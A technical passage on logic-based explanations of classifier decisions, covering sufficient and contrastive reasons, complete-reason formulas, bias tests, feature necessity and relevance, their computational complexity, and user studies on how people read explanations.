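A different objection is that people neither give nor expect complete explanations. Tim Miller's survey of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes how people select one or two causes from many, for example because a cause was abnormal or because it distinguishes what happened from what the listener expected. Some evidence also suggests that people prefer short explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations and repeated variables slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats the preference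 for concise explanations as a general finding of cognitive science.

The evidence is mixed, however. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which people preferred an explanation of a social trend that named several causes to one that named only one, and suggests that an explanation that changes a single factor might seem too shallow.

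A short explanation can include more than one reason. The three reasons in the loan example contain four features between them, while the median *farm-ads* reason alone contains 20. People also select a cause based on what the listener wants to know, whereas the deletion algorithm follows whatever order of features it receives. The preference for selected explanations is a good argument against showing someone 10,000 reasons, but it doesn't justify showing whichever one the program finds first.

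### Evidence from readers

There is little evidence on how people read sufficient reasons. The closest experiments used other kinds of explanation, and none compared a group given a single sufficient reason with a group given several.

There is better evidence that readers draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for medical predictions. One type was counterfactual, for instance that a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. Such an explanation doesn't show how important the two features are. Only 39% of participants recognised this when asked to judge a statement about it, and scores were even lower on the equivalent questions about the other three types. Participants who answered such questions wrongly were also more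 confident than those who answered correctly.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a credit decision. Seven assumed the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones for the original decision. This is close to the mistake of concluding from {age, purpose} that age matters more than credit.

The interviewers then showed the participants three types of explanation side by side, which together contained all the information they needed. This did not reliably correct their mistakes. Participants tended to settle on one explanation they liked, and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already believed.

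A larger online experiment by the same researchers, with 316 participants, tested a chatbot as a remedy. Some of the questions participants faced could not be answered from the explanation shown. Without the chatbot, participants who saw scores for each feature's importance recognised 28.7% of these questions as unanswerable, and those who saw curves of how the prediction changes with one feature recognised 16.4%. Other participants, who had practised with a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show, recognised 49.7% and 34.3%. With a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, the figures were 65.7% and 60.6%. More explanations therefore seem to help readers who also learn what each one can and can't show.

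Two other experiments more directly compared showing one explanation with showing several. In the first, Shitole and colleagues asked 60 engineering students to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph a neural network would classify more confidently as the original class. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Two groups saw a single heatmap of the important regions, produced by one of two standard methods. The third group saw a graph that started from up to three different sets of patches, each sufficient for a confident classification, and showed how far the confidence fell as patches were removed. These students could click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph.

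The students with the graph got 8.6 answers right on average, and those with heatmaps got 5.3 or 5.4, barely more than the five expected from guessing. The graph group took longer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, unlike the heatmap groups. A later article on the same method, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), adds that heatmaps did not significantly change performance compared with no explanation, and that the task used images with multiple explanations. The result therefore doesn't show that the graph helps when an image has only one explanation.

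It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing several explanations, because the graph showed what happens when parts of an image are missing, which is very close to what students were asked. Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more students to test two reduced versions. The first kept the clicking but showed only the sufficient sets of patches, without the graph beneath them, and is the nearest equivalent to a list of sufficient reasons. Students who used it scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. The second kept the graph but removed the clicking. Students who used it also scored lower than those with the full version, but still significantly higher than those with heatmaps. Shitole and colleagues report no such comparison with heatmaps for the version without the graph.

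The second experiment in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023) changed less between groups. It tested counterfactual examples for a refused loan, and the analysis covered 109 people with little knowledge of finance or artificial intelligence. One group saw a single change that would have reversed the decision, a second saw many such changes, and a third saw many along with tools for comparing them. On seven questions that all groups could answer, the groups averaged 4.16, 5.14 and 5.0 respectively. Both groups with many examples did significantly better than the group with one.

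Average satisfaction was 2.1 with one example, 2.5 with several, and 2.9 with several examples and the comparison tools. The improvement over one example was significant only with the tools. According to the abstract of the published article, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, having several examples improved both understanding and satisfaction. The thesis supports this for understanding, but supports it for satisfaction only when readers also had help comparing the examples.

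## Describing the whole set exactly with one formula

A single logical formula can describe the whole set of sufficient reasons, which is useful when one reason is too little for most readers and a list of ten thousand is too long. The orchid with all four features has the sufficient reasons {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. At least one of them holds exactly when (x1 ∧ x4) ∨ (x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4) is true, which simplifies to x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)). Darwiche and Hirth call this formula the complete reason for the decision. For a decision tree, a program can write an equivalent formula in time proportional to the size of the tree, without first finding any of the sufficient reasons.

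### What the complete reason contains

For this orchid, the complete reason is the same as the rule the tree computes, but a complete reason is usually narrower than the classifier's rule. In Darwiche and Hirth's college example, the complete reason for admitting Greg is that he passed the entrance exam and has either applied before or worked. The college also admits Susan, who passed the exam and has high grades, but she doesn't satisfy Greg's formula because she has neither applied before nor worked.

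Darwiche and Ji (2022) prove in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that an instance satisfies a complete reason exactly when the feature values it shares with the original instance are enough to guarantee the decision. Susan shares only the exam result with Greg, and that isn't enough to guarantee admission.

Darwiche and Hirth also prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons, so the sufficient reasons can be recovered from the formula. This needs a proof because joining prime implicants with "or" can create new ones. For example, (p ∧ r) ∨ (q ∧ ¬r) has the further prime implicant p ∧ q, because the formula is true whenever p and q are both true, whatever r is. This cannot happen in a complete reason, because all the conditions come from one instance, which cannot satisfy both r and ¬r.

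Every implicant, meaning any set of conditions that forces the complete reason to be true, contains a sufficient reason. An input that meets these conditions and differs from the instance on every other feature satisfies the complete reason, so it matches at least one sufficient reason in full. Since the input agrees with the instance only on features in the set, the set must contain that sufficient reason. No sufficient reason contains another, so the irreducible implicants are the sufficient reasons.

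According to Darwiche and Hirth, the algorithm that Shih and colleagues used in 2018 computes enough prime implicants to represent the classifier, but not necessarily all of them. With the same small formula and an instance where p, q and r are all true, it can find {p, r} and miss {p, q}.

### Computing it in linear time

Darwiche and Hirth's own method works on Decision-DNNF circuits. In these logical circuits, every "or" has the form (r ∧ μ) ∨ (¬r ∧ ν), where r is a feature and μ and ν are smaller circuits, and the parts of an "and" share no features. A decision tree is one example, since a node that tests r continues with μ if r is 1 and with ν if r is 0. So is an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests features in the same order on every path.

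The method has two steps:

1. Add μ ∧ ν as a third option to every "or". This doesn't change what the circuit computes, because r makes no difference when μ and ν both hold.
2. Replace every condition that the instance doesn't satisfy with 0.

If the instance has r = 1, the "or" becomes (r ∧ μ) ∨ (μ ∧ ν), which is equivalent to μ ∧ (r ∨ ν). The instance's own branch must lead to the decision, and either r keeps its value or the other branch leads to the same decision. These two kinds of reason produced the ten trillion reasons in the tree with 127 features. Without the first step, the second would lose every reason that works on both branches, such as {p, q} above. Each step handles each part of the circuit once, so the running time is linear in the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are.

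The circuit has to represent the class that the instance received, so explaining a refusal requires a circuit for "refuse". With a tree, swapping the labels on the leaves is enough, but Darwiche and Ji point out that Decision-DNNF circuits can't be negated efficiently in general. They give linear-size formulas for decision trees and decision graphs, including those with more than two classes, and show how to obtain similar formulas for sentential decision diagrams, whose nodes test whole formulas instead of single features.

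Other classifiers, such as Bayesian networks and random forests, must first be translated into one of these forms, and the result can be large. In Darwiche and Ji's experiments, the decision graph for one Bayesian network classifier with 46 features has about 3.7 million nodes.

### Building the formula for a decision tree

For trees, Audemard and colleagues use a flatter version of the formula, made of clauses. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or". The construction has three steps:

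1. For each path to a leaf of the other class, write a clause stating that at least one test on the path has the opposite result.
2. Delete from each clause every condition that the instance doesn't satisfy.
3. Delete every clause that contains all the conditions of another clause.

The orchid tree has seven paths to "not Cattleya". For the orchid with all four features, step 2 deletes every negated condition.

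| Path to "not Cattleya" | Clause after step 1 | Clause after step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | x1 ∨ x2 | x1 ∨ x2 | keep |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 | x1 ∨ x3 | keep |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4 | x1 ∨ x4 | delete |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0, x4 = 0 | ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 | x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 | delete |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4 | x2 ∨ x4 | delete |
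| x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x4 = 0 | ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4 | x3 ∨ x4 | delete |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4 | x4 | keep |

The remaining clauses are (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ x3) and x4. Their conjunction is equivalent to x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)), which is the complete reason.

They are also the orchid's three contrastive explanations, {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x4}. After step 2, each clause lists the features on which the instance differs from one path to the other class, so changing exactly those features sends the instance down that path. Conversely, any change that alters the decision must put the instance on one of these paths, so it must include every feature on which the original instance differed from that path. Step 3 then removes the sets that contain more features than are needed to change the decision.

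The whole construction takes polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji also show that an instance cannot have more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves of other classes. The number of contrastive explanations for a tree's decision therefore cannot grow exponentially, as the number of sufficient reasons can.

### From contrastive explanations to sufficient reasons and back

The minimal hitting sets of the orchid's three contrastive explanations are {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, which are its sufficient reasons. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, for any classifier they can express in logic, the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations are the sufficient reasons, and the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons are the contrastive explanations. The proof appears in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, the published version of *On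 Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They derived the result from a theorem Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems, but it also has a short direct proof.

Let S be a set of the instance's feature values. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, the decision can change while every value in S stays the same, so S doesn't guarantee the decision. Conversely, if S doesn't guarantee the decision, some other instance agrees with the original on S but receives a different decision. The features on which the two instances differ contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. So S guarantees the decision exactly when it is a hitting set for the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets.

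For the other direction, let C be a set of features that we can change. Changing them can alter the decision if and only if the remaining values don't guarantee it, meaning that no sufficient reason lies entirely outside C. So C must share a feature with every sufficient reason, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that do.

A few contrastive explanations can therefore represent a huge number of sufficient reasons. The comb-shaped tree with 21 features has 1,024 shortest sufficient reasons but only 11 contrastive explanations. Ten of these pair a spine feature with its side feature, and the eleventh is the last spine feature alone. Each of the 21 features appears once across the 11 sets, whereas the full list of reasons has 11,264 feature entries.

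The difference is even greater in the tree with 127 features. It has 64 negative leaves, and each follows a test that appears nowhere else, so no clause contains another. The instance with more than ten trillion sufficient reasons therefore has 64 contrastive explanations, with 256 entries in all.

Ignatiev and colleagues also use the link to list the sufficient reasons of classifiers that aren't trees. Their program keeps the contrastive explanations it has found and computes a minimal hitting set for them. If this set guarantees the decision, it is a sufficient reason. If not, a logic solver finds an instance that matches the set but receives another decision, and the program extracts a new contrastive explanation from that instance.

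Suppose the program already has {x4} and {x1, x2} for the orchid and tests {x2, x4}. An orchid with few leaves and sympodial growth but small, scentless flowers is not a Cattleya, so the test fails and produces the missing contrastive explanation {x1, x3}. The program can then find {x2, x3, x4}.

### Counts on real data

Audemard and colleagues counted the contrastive explanations in the same experiment in which they counted the sufficient reasons.

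| Dataset | Sufficient reasons (median) | Contrastive explanations (median) | Contrastive explanations (maximum) | Features in a contrastive explanation (median) | Features in a contrastive explanation (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending loan | 459,258,918,095,775 | 157 | 311 | 3 | 12 |
| adult | not reported | 201 | 470 | 4 | 16 |
| mnist38 | 14,849,376 | 62 | 107 | 3 | 11 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 54 | 145 | 3 | 16 |
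| contraceptive | 20.5 | 21 | 52 | 2 | 11 |
| compas | 16 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 11 |

A person who spent ten seconds on each could read the 157 contrastive explanations for the median lending loan instance in 26 minutes. For the contraceptive data, contrastive explanations are no fewer than sufficient reasons, but they are shorter, with a median of two features against 11.

The saving is much less reliable for other classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the explanations of both kinds for boosted trees trained on six datasets. The contrastive explanations were more numerous on every dataset, by 7% to 84%. For German credit data, an instance had on average 59.2 sufficient reasons and 66.8 contrastive explanations. The contrastive explanations were again shorter, averaging 3.6 features against 7.5.

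The number of reasons also depends on how features are defined. Audemard and colleagues counted every threshold test as a separate feature, and one *adult* instance had more than 10^25 sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji treat each numerical attribute as one feature, whose values are the intervals between the tree's thresholds. In their *adult* tree, instances had an average of 2.8 sufficient reasons and 5.6 contrastive explanations. But that tree was also pruned and had only 726 nodes, compared with about 12,900 in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from treating each attribute as one feature.

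Even with this treatment, a decision can have a large number of reasons. In Darwiche and Ji's tree for the *gisette* dataset, instances averaged 3,288 sufficient reasons and 32 contrastive explanations. The average for sufficient reasons excludes 486 instances that reached the 60-second time limit. Across all 13,963 instances in the experiment, listing the sufficient reasons timed out 2,222 times. Listing the contrastive explanations timed out 19 times, all on decision graphs rather than trees.

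### Questions one can answer without a list

A complete reason is monotone, meaning that changing an input's feature values to match the instance's can never turn the formula from true to false. This makes many questions easy to answer. For example, a given set of the instance's values guarantees the decision exactly when the formula is true with those conditions set to true and all others set to false. One can also identify the features that occur in every reason and those that occur in none.

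Darwiche and Hirth use the formula to define two everyday kinds of statement precisely. A decision was made "because" of certain feature values if they form its only sufficient reason. For example, the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades, but no such statement is true of Greg, who has two sufficient reasons. The second kind has the form "the decision would be the same even if this were different, because of that". To check it, one changes the instance and computes the complete reason for the new decision.

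The formula also provides a test for bias. A classifier should not use protected features, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change the decision. They prove that a decision is biased exactly if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. A sufficient reason without protected features would guarantee the decision whatever values those features have. To test for bias, one sets every unprotected condition in the formula to true and every protected condition to false. The decision is biased exactly if the formula is then false. This happens exactly if at least one contrastive explanation consists entirely of protected features.

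A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased if any sufficient reason for any of its decisions includes a protected feature, even if that decision is unbiased.

The article illustrates both tests with a college that has a more complicated admission rule. Among applicants who passed the exam, the college admits first-time applicants with good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone who has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, even if they didn't pass the exam. The hometown is the protected feature. Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience, and the college admits all three. The contrastive explanations below follow from the sufficient reasons in the article.

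| Applicant | First application? | Rich hometown? | Contrastive explanations | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | {hometown}, {exam, grades}, {exam, work}, {earlier application, grades, work} | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | {exam, grades}, {exam, work}, {exam, hometown}, {first application, hometown}, {grades, work} | no |
| April | yes | no | {exam}, {first application}, {grades, work} | no |

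The college would have rejected Scott if he had come from a different hometown. It would have admitted Robin either way, but her hometown appears in two of her contrastive explanations, so the classifier is biased. For example, if she had failed the exam, the college would still have admitted her, but only because of her hometown. None of April's explanations include hometown, although the same biased classifier made that decision. A classifier can therefore be biased even when a particular decision is unbiased and no protected feature appears in its reasons.

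Disclosing the complete reason would also prevent the lender in the example from explaining the refusal of a foreign-born applicant selectively. The formula is "no savings, and either a new job or foreign-born", so the lender could not show the reason that mentions the new job and hide the one that mentions being foreign-born.

The tests depend on a correct list of protected features. A classifier that uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity passes them if the list contains only ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth mention postcodes as a feature one might want to protect, for this or another reason, but someone has to decide to include them.

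### Necessary reasons and features with several values

Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". The term is easy to confuse with "necessary feature", a feature that occurs in every sufficient reason. The set {x1, x2} is a necessary reason for classifying the orchid as a Cattleya, because changing both features changes the result. But neither x1 nor x2 is a necessary feature, since each is missing from one of the sufficient reasons. Only x4 is a necessary feature, and {x4} is a necessary reason by itself. Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" differently in 2020, to mean a decision's only sufficient reason.

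With yes-or-no features, there is only one way to change all the features in a necessary reason, and doing so always changes the decision. When features have more than two possible values, the result can depend on which new values one chooses. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, a college rejects an applicant who has a test score below 1450 and a medium grade average, and who failed the essay and the interview. One necessary reason is {grades, essay}. If the applicant had high grades and had passed the essay, the college would have admitted them. If they had low grades and had passed the essay, the college would still have rejected them, but the unchanged test score and interview result would not have guaranteed rejection by themselves.

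Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, make such explanations more informative by allowing each condition to cover several values. In their example, a classifier judges a patient susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. An ordinary sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. The general version is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A or B. The ordinary reasons are the same for a second classifier, but its general version has "A or O" instead, so only the general reasons distinguish the two classifiers here.

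The ordinary necessary reason {blood type, weight} for the first classifier's decision is also vague, because only three of the six ways to change both features change the decision. One general necessary reason is "blood type A, B or AB, or overweight". This is false only if the patient has blood type O and a weight that is normal or too low, and both of these cases change the decision. Ji and Darwiche prove that making a general necessary reason false always changes the decision.

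A list of all the ordinary sufficient reasons, or of all the necessary ones, is equivalent to the complete reason, but neither list of general reasons is equivalent to the more detailed formula from which Ji and Darwiche derive them. Keeping all the information in that formula therefore requires keeping the formula itself.

### Whether people can use the formula

The formula is exact but hard to read. The linear-size version is roughly as large as the tree, and a lending loan tree has about 2,600 nodes. The set of clauses is shorter, with 157 clauses of about three conditions each, but it still describes the reasons only indirectly. To find one sufficient reason, a reader has to choose features that satisfy every clause and then check that none is superfluous. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with all the clauses available. A program can do this work, but the reader then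 sees the program's answers instead of the formula.

For smaller sets, the clauses are more practical. The median compas instance has 13 contrastive explanations of about two features each and 16 sufficient reasons of about six features each. Someone could read either list, but the list of contrastive explanations is about a quarter as long.

A further difficulty is that contrastive explanations answer "why not?", while sufficient reasons answer "why?". Audemard and colleagues treat these as separate questions and conclude that, for trees, "why not?" is easier to answer in full. Because the complete set of either kind of explanation determines the complete set of the other, the full list of contrastive explanations answers both questions, but a single contrastive explanation does not.

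The loan applicant with the reasons {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance} is an example of the difference. Her contrastive explanations are {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}. If she is worried that her balance will fall, she can see from the full list that this alone would not change the decision, because {balance} is not on it. If she saw only {age, credit, balance}, she would have to know that the set contains nothing superfluous and infer that changing just one of its features would not change the decision.

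"Why not?" can also mean "why not this particular class?". An applicant rated as a medium risk may want to know why the rating wasn't low, and a change that makes it high is no help. Ignatiev and colleagues prove their hitting-set result only for the case where a change to any other class counts. Darwiche and Ji handle the narrower question by computing the complete reason for "not low risk", which treats medium and high as one class. The necessary reasons obtained from this complete reason are the smallest sets of features that can be changed to get a low rating.

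Many readers may still want an explanation that compares the causes of two outcomes, the one that occurred and the one that someone expected. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) studies such explanations, and its introduction cites an argument that people often prefer them even when they haven't asked for a comparison.

Contrastive explanations can also reveal what a classifier has learned. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted tree to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Standard importance scores highlighted pixels at the edges without showing why they mattered. For a real 6, many of these pixels were contrastive explanations on their own, so changing any one of them could make the classifier call the image fake. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images rarely had, and the classifier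 had learned to rely on this defect.

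## Features found in every reason and features found in some reason

The complete reason describes all the sufficient reasons exactly, but it can be as hard to read as the tree itself. Audemard and colleagues propose a coarser summary that lists the necessary features, which occur in every sufficient reason for the instance, and the relevant features, which occur in at least one. All other features are irrelevant. For the orchid with the reasons {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, sympodial growth (x4) is necessary and all four features are relevant. For a decision tree, a program can compute both lists in polynomial time, even when there are trillions of sufficient reasons.

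The lists show how much a sensitive feature matters to a decision. Under the biased admission rule in Darwiche and Hirth's college example, a rich hometown is necessary for Scott's admission and relevant but not necessary for Robin's, while April's hometown is irrelevant. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022) gives a similar example that tests a classifier for bias by checking whether any sufficient reason contains the feature "Male".

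According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction", because no sufficient reason contains it. But the classifier may still use that feature. Suppose an orchid is fragrant and sympodial but has many leaves and small flowers. Its only sufficient reason is {x1, x4}, so its leaves and flower size are irrelevant. If it weren't fragrant, the classifier would label it a Cattleya only if it had few leaves and large flowers.

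### Origins in logic-based abduction

Audemard and colleagues took both notions from research on logic-based abduction, citing a 1995 article by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. An abduction problem consists of background knowledge, an observation and a list of hypotheses. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the background knowledge and, combined with it, implies the observation.

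Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, give the example of a sailor who turns up for his usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. He knows that there is no race on a Wednesday if it is calm or stormy, and that it always rains on Wednesdays. The minimal explanations are {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm}. Wednesday is in both, so it is necessary, while calm and storm are relevant but not necessary. Rain is irrelevant, although it would count as relevant if explanations could contain superfluous hypotheses.

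Checking whether some explanation contains a particular hypothesis can be harder than finding an explanation. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Selman and Levesque about a restricted kind of abduction problem. Deciding whether any explanation exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard. The same difference in difficulty appears with classifiers.

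### Reading both lists off a tree

For a tree, both lists come from the reduced clauses, which are also the decision's contrastive explanations. A feature that is alone in a clause is necessary, and every feature that remains in any clause is relevant. For the orchid with all four features, the clauses are (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ x3) and x4, so x4 is necessary and all four features are relevant.

The rule for necessary features works because a sufficient reason must share a feature with every clause. If a clause contains only x4, every sufficient reason must contain x4. If a feature is never alone in a clause, the instance's other features still include one from each clause. Those other features therefore guarantee the decision, and the deletion algorithm can find a sufficient reason that omits the feature.

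To see why every remaining feature is relevant, take a feature x in a clause C. The construction has already deleted every clause that contains all of another clause's features, so each clause other than C has at least one feature outside C. The set of x and all features outside C therefore shares a feature with every clause, so it guarantees the decision. Running the deletion algorithm on this set gives a sufficient reason that still contains x, because x is the set's only feature from C. For x2 and the clause (x1 ∨ x2), the set is {x2, x3, x4}, which is already a sufficient reason.

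Deleting the longer clauses is essential because they can add irrelevant features. For the fragrant, sympodial orchid with many leaves and small flowers, the clauses before deletion include x1, x4, (x1 ∨ ¬x2) and (¬x3 ∨ x4), which would wrongly make the leaves and flowers relevant. Only x1 and x4 remain after the deletion.

For any classifier, a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) also proves that listing the contrastive explanations is a polynomial-time test of relevance for trees. Similarly, a feature occurs in every contrastive explanation exactly when it is a sufficient reason by itself, as the credit score and the bank balance each are in the loan example.

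Audemard and colleagues give the running time for both lists as O((n + |T|) × |T|), where n is the number of features. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, correct this to O(n|T|²). The original proof wrongly assumes that the clauses together are no larger than the tree. They can be larger because a test near the root appears in the clause of every path below it. For example, the orchid tree has 23 nodes, but its seven clauses contain 25 conditions before any reduction. The number of clauses can grow in proportion to |T|, each clause can have up to n conditions, and the program may have to compare every pair of clauses.

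For the average recidivism tree, the original formula gives about 190 million steps and the corrected one about 28 billion. These are rough worst-case figures, and Audemard and colleagues found the computation efficient in practice.

### Testing necessity with a single change

Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that, for any classifier, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. The proof considers the instance's values for all the features except x:

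- If these values guarantee the decision, they contain a sufficient reason. That reason doesn't include x, so x is not necessary. The guarantee also means that no change to x alone can alter the decision.
- If they don't guarantee the decision, no smaller set of them does either, so every sufficient reason contains x. Only x was free to vary, so some other value of x must change the decision.

For the orchid with all four features, changing one feature at a time therefore shows which are necessary. Only the change to x4 gives "not Cattleya".

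Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, had already shown that testing whether a feature is necessary takes only one check of whether a set of values guarantees the decision. For a neural network, such a check is usually hard because many features can vary at once. Testing necessity varies only one feature, so the check only needs to run the network once for each of that feature's other values. With n yes-or-no features, finding all the necessary ones takes n + 1 runs, including one on the original instance. For a greyscale image with 784 pixels and 256 possible values per pixel, it takes about 200,000 runs.

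Numerical features can have infinitely many values, so one can't test them all. If the classifier only compares a feature with fixed thresholds, as a decision tree does, testing one value from each interval between thresholds is enough. The number of intervals is at most proportional to the size of the tree. A neural network that multiplies and adds its inputs has no such list of thresholds, and a finite set of test values could miss a change in the classifier's decision between them.

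For trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes find all the necessary features in O(|X| + |T|) time, without building the clauses. With yes-or-no features, their algorithm follows the instance's path and, at each node, checks where the instance would end up if it took the other branch and kept its other values. If the result changes, the feature tested at that node is necessary. Features the path doesn't test can't be necessary, since changing them leaves the instance on the same path.

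Nearly the same method works for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. As in a tree, no path tests the same feature twice. A feature on the instance's path is necessary exactly when the two branches from its node give the instance different results. (The article's proof mistakenly says that the two results must be equal.)

Which features are necessary can depend on whether each test or each attribute counts as a feature. In the comb-shaped tree with 21 features, suppose again that each of the ten pairs of spine and side tests compares a different attribute with the thresholds 50 and 30. If each test counts as a feature, only the last feature is necessary for an instance that passes every test, because failing just one of the other tests doesn't change the decision. But if any of the ten attributes is lowered to 20, the instance fails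 both of that attribute's tests and the decision changes. All ten attributes are necessary, along with the last feature, when each attribute counts as one feature. The 2021 experiment counted each test separately, so it may have missed necessary attributes.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their characterisation "bittersweet", because it also shows how strict the condition is. The loan applicant with the reasons {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance} has no necessary features. The empty list shows that she would still get the loan after any single change, but it doesn't explain why she got it.

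The article also proves that a feature is relevant for some instance exactly when it is necessary for some instance, possibly a different one. For example, x2 is not necessary for the orchid with all four features, but it would be necessary if the orchid had no fragrance. A protected feature in any sufficient reason therefore shows that the classifier is biased, because some instance's classification must change when only that feature changes.

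### Why relevance is harder

Testing whether a feature is necessary means checking only one set of values, but there can be exponentially many sets that might show it is relevant. The table shows how hard the two tests are for various classifiers with yes-or-no features.

| Classifier | Is the feature necessary? | Is the feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time |
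| Ordered binary decision diagram | linear time | open in 2025 |
| Free binary decision diagram | linear time | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| DNF classifier | polynomial time | hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Neural network or random forest | polynomial time | at most the second level |

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the class. A DNF classifier is a list of rules that returns 1 if at least one rule has all its conditions met. An NP-complete problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

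Deciding whether a feature is relevant is in NP whenever one can check in polynomial time whether a set of values guarantees the decision. To verify that a feature is relevant, one checks that a proposed set includes it, guarantees the decision and has no superfluous feature. For a DNF classifier, even checking whether a set guarantees the decision is hard.

Huang and colleagues prove that relevance is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers by turning a logical formula into a classifier. For the formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q), the classifier has one feature for each of p, ¬p, q and ¬q, and an extra feature e. It returns 1 if at least one of these conditions holds:

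- The features for p and ¬p are both 1.
- The features for q and ¬q are both 1.
- The feature e is 1, and so is at least one feature from each clause of the formula.

When every feature is 1, two of the instance's sufficient reasons are {p, ¬p} and {q, ¬q}. A reason that contains e can't contain either of these pairs, because e would then be superfluous. Such a reason therefore describes a consistent way to satisfy the formula. Here the reasons {e, p, ¬q} and {e, ¬p, q} correspond to the formula's two solutions. If the formula had no solution, e would be irrelevant. An efficient test for relevance would therefore also determine whether formulas of this kind have a solution.

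### Testing relevance with logic solvers

Huang and colleagues also developed algorithms that test relevance with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a logical formula. If a set of values guarantees the decision but no longer does so without x, every sufficient reason inside that set must contain x. This shows that x is relevant, so the algorithms don't need to check whether the set's other features are superfluous.

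For monotonic classifiers, the solver repeatedly proposes a set of features that contains x. The program checks the set by giving all the other features their lowest values and then their highest. If the two results differ, the set doesn't guarantee the decision, and later proposals must include at least one of the features it left out. If the results are the same, the program repeats the check with x also allowed to vary. If the results now differ, x is relevant. Otherwise the set guarantees the decision without x, and later proposals must leave out at least one of the set's other features. If the solver runs out of sets to propose, x is irrelevant.

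In one example, a classifier with four yes-or-no features returns 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. All four features are 1, so the sufficient reasons are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. In the runs Huang and colleagues show, the program needs two proposals to find that x1 is relevant. The first, {x1}, doesn't guarantee the decision. The second, {x1, x2}, does, but not without x1. For x4, the program needs five proposals to rule out every possibility.

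A 2022 test of this method used five deep lattice networks, a type of monotonic neural network, with 200 questions about each. Answering a question took between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds on average, and never more than about 40 seconds. Running the network accounted for over 97% of the time.

A separate method for logical circuits encodes the whole question as one formula. In tests on 11 sentential decision diagrams with 183 to 513 features, the average time per question ranged from 0.5 to 22.7 seconds, but one question took almost 16 minutes. All the experiments ran on a laptop, so current hardware and solvers would probably be faster.

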